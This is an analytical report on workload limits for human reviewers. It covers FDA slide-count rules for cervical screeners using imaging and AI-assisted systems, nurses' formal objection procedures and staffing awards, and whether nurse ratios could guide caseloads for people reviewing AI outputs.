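In July 2010 the FDA replaced these calculations with a simpler rule for both machines. Its unit is the slide equivalent, and a screener may do no more than 100 in a day of at least eight hours. A slide counts as 0.5 if the screener looks only at the selected fields, 1 for a full manual review, and 1.5 for both:

0.5 × (fields only) + 1 × (full review only) + 1.5 × (both) ≤ 100

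The table works through one of the FDA's examples.

| Kind of review | Slides | Each counts as | Slide equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional smears, full manual review | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Liquid-based slides, full manual review | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Selected fields only | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Total | 115 | | 95 |

At 4.8 minutes per slide equivalent, this day must include at least 7.6 hours of screening. The screener has five slide equivalents left, enough for ten more slides if the fields the machine selects all look normal. If the tenth slide needs a full review, the total would reach 101, so that review has to wait or go to someone else. A sensible supervisor would therefore plan for fewer than 100.

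The rule is stricter than the trial data would require. It allows 2.4 minutes for the selected fields instead of Faison's 1.35. With full reviews on 22 percent of slides, the average slide counts as 0.72 of a slide, so the daily maximum falls from 200 slides to 138. A screener can still reach 200 only if no slide needs a full review. The FDA added that laboratories should never use the maximum as a productivity target.

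According to Bredt, some people in cervical screening thought 1.5 was too much because a screener who has just looked at the fields already has an impression of the slide. But counting the slide as 1 would leave no extra time for the slides most likely to matter.

### What happened when screeners sped up

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging*, tested higher workloads with three screeners at a laboratory in Indianapolis. The screeners worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked them to try for about 15 percent more. Their colleagues rescreened all 9,667 slides.

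| | Usual pace | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Hours of screening per day | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full manual review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides marked abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| False-negative rate | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The rise in the false-negative rate, the share of abnormal slides that the screeners missed, could be due to chance, because it is based on only 11 known missed slides in the first phase and 21 in the last. The real numbers were probably higher, since rescreening finds only about 30 percent of missed slides, according to an estimate cited by Elsheikh and colleagues.

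The paper's totals for the fastest phase also don't agree. The three screeners' individual results add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107, or 8.6 percent, but the combined results list 300, or 9.7 percent. The fall from 10.4 percent is statistically significant only if the total is 267.

Other evidence from the study makes a real decline more likely. Among slides that the screeners marked as having atypical cells, the share from patients with high-risk human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer, rose from 48 to 59 percent. We would expect this rise if the screeners had begun to overlook less obvious cases. In interviews afterwards, they said they had ignored subtle signs that would normally have led them to examine the whole slide, and two said they had used a timer to keep pace.

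The researchers had told the screeners that the higher numbers were not a quota, but the screeners set themselves one anyway. They stopped asking colleagues about difficult slides because it took too long. Sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They felt guilty about paying less attention to patients, became unfriendly to coworkers and said they couldn't routinely work at that speed.

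Under the 2010 rule, their workload rose from about 66 slide equivalents a day to 83. This was still within the current legal limit, which is about 84 for 6.7 hours of screening.

Elsheikh reports that Levi and colleagues repeated the experiment with three screeners using the FocalPoint system. Slides per day rose 49 percent, from 76.7 to 114.1, while full manual reviews fell from 38 to 19 percent of slides and slides marked abnormal fell from 15.5 to 10.5 percent. Slide equivalents, the official count, rose only about 17 percent, from 67 to 79, because the screeners did fewer full reviews.

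A weakness of the counting rule is that a screener who stops investigating doubtful slides appears less busy, because each slide then counts for less. An employer that counted overrides as extra work for AI reviewers would have the same problem.

Six screeners is a very small sample, and both studies lasted only weeks. The Indianapolis screeners had little time to adapt or get feedback, and may have been less careful because they knew colleagues would recheck everything. But comparing the same people at different speeds avoids the problem that fast and slow screeners may differ in skill. Elsheikh also describes a 2010 review that compared the ThinPrep system with manual screening. The machine consistently helped screeners find more high-grade lesions, the changes most likely to become cancer, at 60 to 103 slides a day, but not above 103.

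In 2011 an American Society of Cytopathology task force chaired by Elsheikh recommended that screeners average no more than 70 slide equivalents a day and screen for no more than seven hours a day, with compulsory breaks. To keep screeners from skipping full reviews, it recommended that they fully review at least 15 percent of slides, or twice the percentage with abnormal cells if that was higher. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, agreed that almost any lower limit would be an improvement but argued that changing the number was not enough.

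Many laboratories were already well below the maximum. In a survey of 31 laboratories with 312 screeners, all the hospital laboratories averaged fewer than 100 slides a day, and 88 percent of the others averaged 120 or fewer. However, the survey included few large commercial laboratories, where the pressure was probably greatest.

### Timing 102 screeners

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) planned a larger study of how long the work takes. According to a document on omb.report, one reason was that recent research suggested the manufacturers' limits were excessive. CDC's *OMB Supporting Statement B Cytology Workload Assessment and Measure* describes plans to invite all 1,245 US cytology laboratories, with 6,064 cytotechnologists, to answer a survey alongside the timing study.

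Gutierrez, an FDA official, presented times from 102 screeners in 2016. The median time for a full manual review was close to 4.8 minutes, so the limit that experts had chosen without data matched ordinary practice. This doesn't show that the limit is safe, because screeners had worked under it for more than 20 years and laboratories may have organised the day around it. Gutierrez also didn't report error rates.

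Another drawback of using the median is that half of all reviews take longer. Gutierrez noted that the limit of 100 might have to change if the count were based on the 75th percentile, the time within which three-quarters of reviews are finished.

Gutierrez proposed giving each screener personal weights instead. Everyone would start with the median times, and the imaging system would update the weights from that person's work over the previous two to four weeks, within a fixed range. This would suit naturally slow or fast screeners. But if the updates used only time, a screener who rushed for a month would get lower weights and so be allowed more slides the next month. The weights would also have to depend on accuracy, which is much harder to measure over a few weeks. When the FDA authorised an AI system in 2024, it used the same weight of 0.5 for every screener.

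### The AI system authorised in 2024

That system is Hologic's Genius Digital Diagnostics System, which lets screeners work from a computer display instead of a microscope. According to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, a neural network picks out the cells that seem most relevant from a digital scan of the slide. The system displays them in a gallery of five rows of six images, with up to six more available in each row. The screener must look through the whole gallery and can zoom in on any other part of the slide before making the diagnosis. If still unsure, the screener or a pathologist should examine the glass slide under a microscope.

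The AI can leave an abnormality out of the gallery, so the screener may not see it. The manufacturer, Hologic, tested for this with 30 abnormal slides, each scanned nine times (*Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm*, 2024). Three screeners found at least one abnormal image in the gallery every time. The sample is small, but it suggests that when screeners using the system miss an abnormal slide, the gallery often contains an abnormal image.

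Each AI-assisted review counts as 0.5 slide equivalents, or 1.5 if the screener also examines the glass slide. A screener could do 180 AI-assisted reviews without the glass slide and six with it, for a total of 99 slide equivalents. A screener who examines no glass slides can do at most 200 reviews a day, an average of 144 seconds each.

Elsheikh had already calculated how the 144 seconds would be divided on the older ThinPrep machine. Handling the slide took 48 seconds and computer work took 43, which left 53 seconds for the 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds each. Digital images remove most of the handling, and Murphy and Lemeshev found that handling less glass made the Genius workflow substantially more efficient than their laboratory's ThinPrep workflow. If the computer work still takes 43 seconds and handling takes no time, a Genius user has 101 seconds for the 30 main images, or 3.4 seconds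 each.

Hologic timed 12 screeners at four laboratories as they reviewed 1,994 cases with the AI. Each screener read all of the nearly 500 cases at their own laboratory. The table shows results for five of the 12. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal slides that the screener flagged, and specificity is the share of normal slides the screener cleared.

| Screener | Median time per case | Sensitivity | Specificity |
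|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 46 seconds | 92.3% | 93.8% |
| Second fastest | 57 seconds | 93.8% | 91.6% |
| Lowest sensitivity | 116 seconds | 81.3% | 96.8% |
| Second slowest | 136 seconds | 92.7% | 91.6% |
| Slowest | 148 seconds | 98.0% | 72.6% |

Eleven of the 12 screeners had median times below 144 seconds, so the limit gives most of them more time than they typically used. Hologic reported correlation coefficients of 0.003 between time and sensitivity and 0.180 between time and specificity, and concluded that time had not affected accuracy.

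The charts label those two figures as r², the square of the correlation. If that label is right, the correlations are about 0.05 and 0.42 in size. A correlation of 0.42 is not especially low, but it comes almost entirely from the slowest screener, who caught nearly every abnormal slide and wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the normal ones.

With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a real relationship. Its result of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.6.

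Comparing different people also doesn't show how a caseload limit would affect each person's work. The fastest screener may have been quick because of skill or experience, which the others wouldn't gain by being made to work at 46 seconds a case. The Indianapolis study was small, but it is more relevant because the same people changed their speed.

The screeners in Hologic's study did not work on it full time, so the results don't show how well anyone reads the 200th case of the day. The screener with a median of 104 seconds per case took more than 644 seconds, or nearly 11 minutes, on one case in 20, although interruptions may account for some of that time.

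The study also had an unusually high share of abnormal slides, between 31 and 39 percent at each laboratory, compared with 7.3 percent in the ThinPrep trial that led to the 2003 approval. People miss more of what they seldom see, and Birdsong cites research that found this in cytologists. The study's mix may therefore have made the screeners look more accurate than they would be in routine work, where Birdsong expected HPV vaccination to make abnormal slides rarer still. The mix may also have slowed the screeners down, since suspicious cells take longer to judge.

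In the same trial, teams of one screener and one pathologist caught 81.5 percent of high-grade lesions and cancers with the AI and 74.0 percent with ordinary manual review. They also raised more false alarms with the AI, correctly ruling out high-grade lesions and cancers in 94.8 percent of the remaining slides, compared with 97.2 percent without it. All the teams did the manual review first and the AI review last, at least four weeks later, so some may have recognised a few slides. At one of the four laboratories, teams caught fewer abnormal slides of all grades with the AI than with manual review.

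These results are a good reason to use the system, but the screeners worked at their own pace, and nobody tested whether they would catch as many lesions at 200 cases a day. Hologic's instructions leave some of that problem to laboratories, which must set a personal limit for each screener and reassess it every six months.

### New York and the federal review

New York has a stricter limit of 80 gynecologic slides a day, and Paxton reported in 2010 that California did as well. A New York screener who also examines other kinds of slides may examine 100 a day in total, including at most 80 gynecologic slides. A laboratory director can raise the gynecologic limit to as many as 96 for a screener who examines only those slides and has a good accuracy record, but must notify the state.

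In August 2026 the New York State Department of Health proposed raising the general limit to 100 and removing the exception. Screeners would still have personal limits, reviewed every six months, or every three months during their first year with a semi-automated device. New York State Senate records show that state law requires workload standards at least as strict as the federal ones, so New York cannot set the limit above 100.

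If the state counts an AI-assisted review as half a slide, as the FDA does, the change would raise the daily maximum from 160 reviews to 200 and cut the average time for each from 180 seconds to 144. The proposal cites no evidence that screeners can do this safely. It would also let every laboratory director allow 100 slides a day, whereas under the current rule screeners must qualify for any limit above 80.

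Comments closed on 4 September 2026, according to the Wadsworth Center's *Laboratory Standards*. The state had apparently not announced a decision by early December, so the limit remains 80. The previous revision of New York's pathology standards took effect 13 months after comments closed, though it drew only three comments, according to the New York State Department of Health's *Comments and Responses to Proposed Pathology Standards* (2026). At that pace, a new limit would take effect in about October 2027.

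The federal government is also reconsidering its laboratory rules, most of which have barely changed since 1992. On 16 July 2026, CMS and the CDC asked for public comment on many subjects, according to National Law Review's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026). They asked how laboratories use AI to interpret results and read tissue slides, and how they check that it works. The list of subjects includes specialties such as microbiology and blood transfusion testing, but not cytology workload. Commenters could still bring up the slide limit when answering the AI questions.

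According to the College of American Pathologists, CMS ended a temporary policy that had let screeners review digital cytology slides away from the laboratory. Since 23 March 2026, they have had to review them on the premises of a certified laboratory.

The comment period ended on 14 September 2026, and CMS had apparently not proposed any new rules by early December. If CMS takes up the slide limit, it will do so without the advisory committee that heard arguments over cytology workload in 2012 and 2016. The US health department dissolved that committee in 2025.

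## How formal workload objections work in practice

A legal limit like the one on cervical slides protects people only if someone notices when an employer breaks it. Most nurses have no legal limit on how many patients they can be assigned, but many can file a form called an assignment despite objection, which records that they accepted an assignment under protest because it seemed unsafe. Unions usually supply the forms, and what management must do about them depends on the union's contract or state law.

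### One objection from start to finish

Suppose a nurse on a surgical ward in California is assigned six patients for a night shift, one more than state law allows. She can follow the steps in *A Nurses' Guide to Filling Out an Assignment Despite Objection (ADO) Form*, published in 2020 by National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses. She first objects aloud to a manager or nursing supervisor. Telling the charge nurse, a colleague who runs the ward during the shift, isn't enough. The supervisor might find another nurse or move a patient elsewhere. If neither happens, the nurse takes all six patients under protest and fills in the form.

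The nurse ticks her grounds for objecting, most of which correspond to a California hospital regulation. They include a breach of the nurse-to-patient ratios, too few staff for the patients' acuity, no orientation to the ward and no nurse to cover breaks. She also writes down how many nurses and aides were on duty, whether she missed a meal or worked overtime, and what went wrong. She can leave the part about harm to patients until the end of the shift or the next day.

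The form has four copies, each a different colour. The nurse keeps the gold one, and the white goes to the supervisor and the green to the union's representative. The pink goes to the Professional Practice Committee, which looks for patterns in the forms and raises them with management. Under the 2020 guide, managers have a week to reply in writing or to tell the nurse and the committee that they need longer. They send the reply to the nurse, the committee's chair and the hospital's chief nurse.

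Some of the six patients will have gone home by then. Only the spoken protest can change the workload that night, and the paperwork mainly helps later shifts.

The union has since revised the procedure. National Nurses United's *A Nurses' Guide to Filling Out an Inpatient Assignment Despite Objection (ADO)*, from 2022, replaces the one-week deadline for a reply with "in a timely manner", which is harder to enforce. It also tells nurses to file even when the supervisor solves the problem. This is an improvement, because a committee that receives only reports of unsolved problems can't tell how often a spoken protest works.

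### Objecting is safer for the nurse than refusing

The nurse could also refuse the sixth patient. *Patient Safety* (2009), a position statement from the American Nurses Association, states that nurses have a professional right to accept or reject any assignment that puts patients or themselves at serious risk, or to object to it in writing. But a professional association can't stop an employer from punishing a nurse who rejects an assignment.

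The West Virginia Board of Registered Nurses' *Accepting & Rejecting an Assignment* (2010, revised June 2025) says that a hospital may discipline or dismiss a nurse who refuses an assignment, even if she has a legitimate safety concern. If she accepts the patients and then walks out, she may have abandoned them, and the board can take action against her licence.

Under the definition used by the College of Nurses of Ontario, which regulates the province's nurses, a nurse abandons a patient if she accepts an assignment and then stops care without the patient asking her to, without arranging a replacement and without allowing reasonable time for one to be arranged. Declining an assignment before accepting it isn't abandonment under this definition, but the nurse must still raise her concerns with her employer, help plan the patients' care and document her decision.

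A refusal to work can turn into a formal objection within minutes. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces US labour law in most private companies, describes an intensive care unit where nurses typically had no more than two patients each. One day several nurses were assigned three patients, and one was assigned four. They refused to work at first, then filed written protests and worked the shift.

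### Whether the form shifts responsibility to management

Unions often tell nurses that filing protects them legally. The 2020 guide says the form "shifts responsibility back to management". *Purpose of Assignment Despite Objection Form*, from NFFE Local 1, a union of US federal employees, says almost the same. In Canada, the Ontario Nurses' Association's *Reporting Workload Concerns* goes further and says the local version of the form shifts "legal liability" to administrators and the employer.

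American regulators hold nurses responsible for the assignments they accept. In West Virginia, a nurse who accepts an assignment becomes "ethically and legally responsible" for her patients' care. The hospital shares the risk of liability with her but doesn't take it over. The Maryland Nurses Foundation's *Giving, Accepting, or Rejecting a Work Assignment*, endorsed by the state's nursing board and hospital association, states that a nurse who accepts an assignment and documents her concerns is still legally responsible for the patients. The North Dakota Board of Nursing's *Temporary Reassignment* likewise holds nurses accountable for the care they provide.

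These guides are not court rulings, and the Maryland one is explicitly not binding. They mostly cover nurses sent to unfamiliar wards, rather than nurses with too many patients. Even so, a union probably can't change a nurse's legal duties by printing a sentence on a form that the hospital never agreed to. The guides don't apply in Ontario, where the form is at least part of a procedure agreed in the hospital's contract with the union.

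The form can still help a nurse as evidence. If a patient dies and the family sues, the nurse's gold copy shows that a named supervisor knew about the shortage at a particular time. According to the 2022 guide, the forms are admissible in court.

A written objection can also be used against the nurse who wrote it. In West Virginia, the board can discipline a nurse for taking on work when she "knows or has reason to know" that she is not competent to do it. If she objects that she has never looked after heart patients and then looks after them anyway, her objection can be evidence against her. An objection to having eight patients describes the hospital's failure instead.

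National Nurses United seems to have moved away from its original claim. The 2022 guide no longer promises that responsibility shifts, although the form it reproduces still declares the hospital responsible for any harm. *Assignment Despite Objection*, the April 2025 version, drops that declaration too. The nurse confirms only that she has warned the supervisor and will do her best under protest, which is about all a form can do by itself.

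### Texas protects the nurse while a committee decides

The Texas Occupations Code's *Request for Peer Review Committee Determination* (2025) gives nurses legal protection when they object to an assignment, through a procedure called safe harbor. A nurse who believes that an assignment would violate her duty to a patient can ask for a ruling from a nursing peer review committee, which larger employers of nurses must set up. The state nursing board can't discipline her for doing the work while the committee considers the case. The employer can't punish her for asking, and no employment contract can take the right away.

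The nurse must act in good faith, which means having a reasonable factual or legal basis for the request. According to the Texas Board of Nursing's *General Information About Safe Harbor* (2020), she must invoke safe harbor before she starts the assignment, or when it changes so much that she thinks patients could come to harm. A short written notice to the supervisor is enough at first. If patients need her immediately, she can give the notice aloud and the supervisor must write it down. She must complete a detailed account before she goes home.

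Safe harbor doesn't cover criminal or unprofessional conduct, or work so far beyond the nurse's skills that it would put patients at unjustifiable risk. It also protects her less if she refuses to work while waiting for the committee's finding. Her employer must consider the finding before disciplining her for the refusal, but a nurse administrator who believes in good faith that the finding is wrong doesn't have to follow it.

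The committee answers the Texas Board of Nursing's question of whether the assignment violated the nurse's duty to her patients. It does not decide how many nurses the ward should have, and nothing in this part of the law obliges the hospital to add any, so a nurse could win every safe harbor case she brings and still have eight patients again the following week. The law also doesn't mention lawsuits by patients, so it protects her only from the board and her employer.

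### Ontario sends unresolved complaints to an outside panel

Ontario's procedure is aimed more at correcting workload problems. The Ontario Nurses' Association's *Professional Responsibility Workload Report Form* has spaces for the ward's regular and actual staffing and the day's admissions, discharges and transfers, so it records the turnover that a simple ratio leaves out. The nurse also notes whether the problem is isolated or ongoing and suggests remedies, such as more staff or different shift times.

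The nurse first tries to solve the problem during the shift. If that fails, she has up to ten days to discuss it with her manager and complete the form. The manager has ten days to reply, and the nurse then has 20 days to send the complaint to a joint committee of the hospital and the union. It can therefore take 40 days for a complaint about a single shift to reach the committee, or longer if the two sides agree to extend the deadlines.

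If the joint committee can't resolve the complaint, it can go to an Independent Assessment Committee, a panel of nursing experts that holds a hearing and makes recommendations. The Ontario Nurses' Association's *Workload Improvements* describes this as a last resort. The union lists three examples from 2021: a medical assessment unit, an emergency department and a nursery for newborns who need special care. It reports that hospitals carried out almost all the recommendations from a set of panels it had picked out as recent successes, so the figure doesn't show how often a typical complaint leads to more nurses.

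Neither the Ontario union's guidance nor the American guides include figures on how often managers reply on time. A union could easily publish these figures, since it gets a copy of each form.

### New York nurses can win money

At some New York hospitals, union contracts set the number of nurses for each unit, and an arbitrator can make the hospital pay when it falls short. In *The New York and Presbyterian Hospital v. New York State Nurses Association* (2026), a case with an unusually full public record, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an award of about $275,000 to nurses in a heart and chest intensive care unit.

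The nurses' union filed a grievance in June 2023 about understaffing that went back to January. It asked for arbitration five months later and won in May 2024. The hospital lost in federal district court that December and in the appeals court in July 2026, three and a half years after the first short-staffed shift.

The hospital admitted that it had fewer nurses than the contract required. It argued that it had tried to recruit more and that the unit was never unsafe, according to Felhaber's *Employment Law Report*, a law firm's newsletter. The arbitrator rejected both defences. A nurse in Texas or Ontario has to persuade people that her workload was too heavy, whereas these nurses only had to show that staffing was below the minimum both sides had agreed to.

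The right to money also depended on the contract's wording. The 2015–2018 contract allowed an arbitrator only to direct the hospital to follow the staffing guidelines, but the later contract dropped that restriction. The appeals court did not decide how many nurses the unit needed, because courts review arbitrators' decisions very narrowly.

The arbitrator awarded nurses money only for shifts that were at least three nurses short. For each of those shifts, she took the pay of the missing nurses, subtracted two nurses' pay, and divided the rest among the nurses who had worked. If the contract required 20 nurses, 16 came, and each earned $800 for the shift, the hospital would save $3,200 in wages and owe $1,600 of that, or $100 to each of the 16 nurses.

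Mount Sinai Hospital paid a larger share of the missing wages in an earlier case about its neonatal intensive care unit. The arbitrator multiplied the number of missing nurses by average daily pay of $643, then subtracted 20 percent because the hospital had tried seriously to hire, according to *Mt. Sinai Hospital To Pay Nurses $127K, Unsafe NICU Staffing Fine*. The $127,000 total corresponds to about 247 missing nurse-days over three months. It comes to about $850 each if split evenly among the roughly 150 nurses affected.

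Under both formulas, the hospital owes less than it would have paid to staff the unit properly. Legal fees and bad publicity add to its costs, but an employer that looked only at wages would have little reason to change its staffing. The appeals court accepted the lower amount because the arbitrator meant it to compensate nurses, not to punish the hospital.

The Mount Sinai award was the first of its kind in New York City, according to *Mount Sinai ordered to pay $127K fine for understaffing NICU* (Becker's Hospital Review), and several larger awards followed.

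| Hospital and unit | When the arbitrator ruled | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai, neonatal intensive care | May 2023 | $127,000 |
| Mount Sinai, heart surgery and intensive care | August 2023 | $221,192 |
| Mount Sinai Morningside, emergency department | February 2024 | Nearly $934,000 |
| Mount Sinai West, labour and delivery | Early 2024 | More than $957,000 |
| Mount Sinai, cancer ward | Early 2024 | More than $240,000 |
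| NewYork-Presbyterian, heart and chest intensive care | May 2024 | About $275,000 |
| NewYork-Presbyterian, children's heart intensive care | February 2026 | $399,829 |

Objection forms helped nurses win at least one of these cases. In the heart surgery case, the arbitrator heard testimony from nurses and reviewed their protest forms and the staffing data they recorded each day, according to the New York State Nurses Association (2023), the union that brought the case. He ordered the hospital to follow the ratio, provide breaks and hire more nurses, the union reported in *Mount Sinai Critical Care Nurses Win Safe Staffing Enforcement Award* (2023).

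An award doesn't guarantee better staffing. The Morningside emergency department had already lost a case in June 2023. When the arbitrator looked again in February 2024, staffing had not improved over the previous six months, according to the New York State Nurses Association's *Sinai Slammed With More Than $2 Million in Penalties*.

It also doesn't guarantee prompt payment. In the children's unit, the arbitrator found 614 violations between January 2023 and May 2024. If each was a separate 12-hour shift, the unit was short-staffed on nearly three shifts in five. The award was about $650 per violation, roughly one nurse's daily pay. By February 2026 NewYork-Presbyterian had appealed all three awards against it and nurses had received nothing, according to the New York State Nurses Association's *NewYork-Presbyterian Slammed with Almost $400K in Financial Remedies to RNs* (2026). Unions also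 have more reason to publicise the cases they win, so we can't tell from the table how often nurses lose.

| | Texas | Ontario | New York contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Nursing peer review committee | Panel of nursing experts | Arbitrator |
| What they decide | Whether the assignment violated the nurse's duty to patients | How to fix the workload problem | Whether the hospital broke the contract's staffing numbers |
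| What the nurse can get | Protection from discipline | Recommendations to the hospital | Money and orders to the hospital |
| Main weakness | The hospital need not add staff | At least three earlier stages | Appeals can last for years |

New York has the strongest remedy, but using it requires a union, a contract that sets a numerical workload limit, and enough money to fight a large hospital in court. Texas protects nurses even if they have none of these.

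### Whether the forms identify dangerous wards

Even a form that changes nothing that night could be a useful warning. A doctoral researcher analysed 511 forms that nurses filed between spring 2017 and autumn 2023 at the University Medical Center of Southern Nevada, a 541-bed hospital in Las Vegas. The forms came from 17 medical, surgical and critical care units. Units with more forms also had more adverse events affecting patient safety. The reasons nurses gave, and how serious they thought the problem was, strongly predicted how often emergency response calls, patient transfers and deaths occurred on a unit.

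This supports using the forms as a signal. If one ward sends in 15 forms in a month when it normally sends two, a manager has good reason to look at its staffing that week. The forms take little work to collect, and they can reveal problems that a count of patients per nurse would miss, such as broken equipment or several inexperienced nurses on the same shift.

Objection forms can be mostly accurate and still miss most dangerous shifts. Suppose a ward has 100 dangerously understaffed shifts in a year, and its nurses file forms on 20 of them and on five shifts that were fine. Then 20 of the 25 forms are right, but 80 dangerous shifts go unreported. The Las Vegas total is low enough that this could have happened there, since 511 forms is about one for every 158 shifts if the units ran two shifts a day. Missed breaks were reported far more often on English wards, at one shift in 20, though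 they measure something different.

The Las Vegas results also can't show that filing a form makes patients safer. Units with sicker patients probably have more deaths, and their nurses probably have more reasons to object. Some forms may have been filed after the harm, since a nurse whose patient has just had an emergency has a strong reason to record how short-staffed the ward was. The analysis compared whole units, so the patients who died were not necessarily in the care of the nurses who objected.

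Objection forms may reduce harm even if wards that file more of them have more harm. For example, a calm ward that files few forms might have 10 adverse events per 1,000 patients, while an overloaded ward would have 20 without the forms. If the overloaded ward's nurses file many forms and managers respond well enough to prevent two of those events, it will still have 18. To find out whether filing helps, a hospital could introduce the forms, or a rule requiring same-day replies, on some randomly chosen wards before the others, then compare how staffing and harm changed on each.

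### Retaliation and reasons for not filing

Managers have punished nurses for using the forms. The clearest case is the NLRB's *DHSC, LLC, d/b/a Affinity Medical Center* (2015), about a hospital in Massillon, Ohio. The director of critical care threatened to plaster the forms on the forehead of anyone who submitted one. She examined nurses' patient charts more closely. She also cut the number of nurses in the intensive care unit to retaliate against those she suspected of filing complaints about short staffing.

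The hospital argued that the forms had compromised patient care, and the board found no evidence of that. It ruled that the threats and retaliation were illegal and ordered a senior manager to have a notice of the nurses' rights read aloud to them in working hours. But the staffing cut took place in January 2013 and the ruling came in April 2015. The order also gave the nurses no money for the shifts they worked short-staffed. (The board separately ordered the hospital to reinstate a nurse, Ann Wayt, whom it had fired for supporting the union.)

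Nurses who complain in other ways run similar risks. In 2022 the hospital system UPMC blacklisted Dina Norris, a travelling nurse, after she told the media that nurses at its hospital in Altoona, Pennsylvania, felt pressure to take more patients than they could safely handle. Four years later it agreed to reimburse her lost wages and benefits, according to the Altoona Mirror's *UPMC settles with blacklisted travel nurse* (2026). A Brooklyn hospital acted faster with Sarah Dowd, a nurse practitioner it had suspended without pay. It reinstated her with back pay about a week after a meeting with management, according to BKReader's *Brooklyn Nurse Reinstated After Suspension Over Union Activity*, which relied largely on the union's account. Dowd had more support than most nurses with a complaint can expect, since more than 1,000 people had signed a petition for her.

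The nearest evidence on why nurses stay silent concerns a different kind of form, the patient safety incident report. *Assessment of Patient Safety Culture Among Nurses Working at Tertiary Care Hospitals*, a Saudi survey, found that 83 percent of participants had reported no incidents in the past 12 months. The researchers point to fear that a report would count against the nurse, lack of time and lack of feedback. A similar survey, *Patient Safety Culture*, put the share at 82 percent, and nurses there complained that the form was long and complicated. Some of these nurses may have had nothing to report, so the percentages may overstate how many stayed silent.

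Lack of time is probably a bigger obstacle for workload forms, because the nurses with the most to report have the least time to write. Ontario's union lets nurses complete the form after the shift, though it warns that the details of several bad days can blur together. Texas nurses must write a detailed account before they go home. A fall in the number of forms could therefore mean that staffing has improved, or that nurses have become too busy or too frightened to file. Managers who treat a low count as good news also have a reason to discourage nurses from filing them.

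No state agency can easily correct for this in Texas, because nurses give safe harbor forms to their employer. In *Safe Harbor Forms*, the Texas Board of Nursing asks them not to send it copies.

### Objecting to technology

The 2025 form from National Nurses United lists "disruptive technology" as a ground for objecting. A nurse can tick it if technology doesn't work as intended, such as a monitor that fails to sound an alarm, or if it interferes with her professional judgment. Software that works as designed could still interfere with her judgment. For example, an acuity tool might rate a patient as needing little care when the nurse can see that he is getting worse, and the ward might get fewer nurses as a result. Ticking the box puts the disagreement before a committee that can see whether nurses on other wards have the same disagreement, but it doesn't give her the power to override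 the software.

Someone who checks AI outputs could follow the same steps. A reviewer with 150 insurance refusals to check could tell a manager that the number is unsafe, do the work under protest, and record how many files they didn't have time to read properly. Turning away some of the files would also be easier to justify than turning away a patient, who may need help within minutes. A file can wait if the treatment isn't urgent and the software's refusal doesn't take effect in the meantime.

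The legal protections for nurses extend only partly to people who review AI decisions. "Other licensed professionals", who could include doctors and pharmacists, can use the federal employees' form, but only for assignments that are unsafe for patients or staff. Texas's safe harbor might cover a nurse who reviews refusals for an insurer, if the insurer employs enough nurses to need a peer review committee. But the procedure depends on the nurse having a duty to a patient, and a nurse who only reads files may not have one. Content moderators and loan reviewers generally have no professional licence to protect, and so no regulator whose standards they can cite.

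The right that the NLRB enforced in Ohio isn't specific to nurses. US labour law gives employees the right to act together for mutual protection, which would probably protect a group of reviewers at a private company who objected to their caseload together. A reviewer who complained alone would have a weaker claim, and the law excludes supervisors and independent contractors. It also doesn't require the employer to answer the complaint or reduce the caseload.

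A reviewer's workload objection would be easier to check than a nurse's. The New York nurses had to record their own staffing for months, whereas reviewing software can log how many cases each reviewer had and how long each case stayed open. If an independent recheck of randomly chosen cases showed that reviewers missed more wrong outputs on the days they objected, the objections would be a useful warning of missed errors.

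## Whether nurse ratios can guide limits for AI reviewers

An employer that wants to limit how many AI decisions each reviewer handles could use a number from nursing, such as California's limit of five patients per nurse. It could also use the method of nursing research, which is to measure harm at different workloads and then decide how much harm to accept. Some objections to comparing reviewers with nurses rule out the number but not the method.

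### What the two jobs have in common

Nurses and AI reviewers both have to notice a rare problem among many cases that are fine, and both tend to skip checks that nobody else sees. With less time for each patient or case, ward staff more often failed to respond to patients who were getting worse, cervical screeners ignored subtle signs, and patent examiners made fewer of the rejections that take the most work. The records still look complete, because the slide gets a result and the patent application gets a decision.

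The employer sees the savings before the harm. Wages fall in the first month, while a wrong refusal may come to light a year later or never. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on overloaded human review, explains the problem with two simple formulas:

errors caught = outputs × share that are wrong × share of errors that reviewers notice

errors missed = outputs × share that are wrong × share of errors that reviewers overlook

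Suppose 36 of 1,200 daily outputs (3 percent) are wrong. Reviewers who notice 80 percent of the errors record about 29 overrides and miss 7. If overload cuts the share they notice to 30 percent, they record about 11 overrides and miss 25. A manager who reads only the override log would see fewer errors and might conclude that the software had improved.

### Objections to the number and to the method

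Nurses do much more than watch for trouble. A limit of five patients has to leave time for all their other work, so it is a weak guide to how many cases someone who only reads files can handle.

A nurse's patients can also need help at the same time, while an insurance file can usually wait. The nursing comparison fits better when a person supervises several AI agents live and two of them request approval at once. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review can get worse when such requests come too often or under time pressure. But a limit of five patients per nurse doesn't suggest that five agents per reviewer is the right limit.

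Even among people who check AI outputs, the time needed varies widely. The US limit on cervical screening allows 2.4 minutes for an AI-assisted slide. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, suggested allowing 12 minutes to check an AI-written proposal to repeal a regulation, but an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that this would be rubber-stamping. Both judgments could be right, because the tasks are so different.

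Given these objections, employers shouldn't copy the number from nurse ratios. They can still use the method and measure how many wrong outputs reviewers miss at 50, 100 and 200 cases a day, because that measurement doesn't depend on how nurses spend their time.

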